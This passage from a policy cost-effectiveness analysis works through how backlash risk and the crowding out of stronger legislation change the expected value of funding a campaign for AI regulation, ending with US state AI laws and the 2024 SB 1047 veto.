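The estimate so far assumes that a campaign can only help. Suppose instead that there is an 80 per cent chance that the group adds 2 points to the bill's prospects, and a 20 per cent chance that it offends one party and takes away 5 points. The expected change is:

0.8 × 2 − 0.2 × 5 = 0.6 points

The cost per life rises from $200,000 to about $667,000. If the chance of offending a party is more than about 29 per cent, the campaign does more harm than good on average, and a funder should refuse it even if it cost nothing.

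A successful campaign can also do harm if the law it wins prevents a better one. Suppose a weak law would lower the risk by 1 in 10,000, but without it Congress would have an even chance of soon passing a law three times as effective. Waiting would lower the risk by 1.5 in 10,000 on average, so the weak law does harm if passing it makes Congress lose interest in the subject. But it helps if it gives officials the information and experience they need to write the stronger law.

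The American state laws could either hinder or help further regulation. Companies can now cite three states' rules when they argue that Congress should do no more, or should replace those rules with milder ones. But the incident reports the rules require may give legislators the evidence they lacked in 2024, when Newsom vetoed SB 1047.
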